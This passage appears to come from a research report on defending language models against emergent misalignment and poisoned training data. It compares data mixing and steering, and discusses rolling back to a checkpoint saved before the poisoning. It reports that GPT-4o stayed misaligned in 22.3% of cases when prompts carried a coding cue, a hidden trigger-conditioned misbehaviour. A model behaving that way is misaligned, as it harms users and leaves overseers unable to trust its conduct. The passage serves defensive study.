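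In 2026, David Kaczér and co-workers compared steering with other defences against emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the most effective defence was to mix ordinary instructions and answers into the training data, choosing those to which an aligned model assigned a high probability and a misaligned model a low one. But after mixing, GPT-4o still had a misalignment rate of 22.3% when prompts contained a coding cue, so the ranking might change if researchers repeated the comparison with cues from the training data.

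*Conditional misalignment* did not test steering, so it is unknown whether steering hides misalignment in the same way. A user cannot type an added pattern of activity, so it may be safer for the model to depend on that than on a sentence. But some inputs, such as a request to write a villain's dialogue, might produce similar activity on their own. As with screening by persona vectors, the developer also has to choose the right trait. Steering might also interfere with the model's other learning, as happened when Nadaf removed the relevant directions during training.

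A developer who has found the poisoned data can avoid much of this uncertainty by returning to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning and retraining it without that data. This costs little if the poisoned data was used in fine-tuning but may be prohibitively expensive if it was used in pretraining, and an organisation that has only the finished model can't do it.
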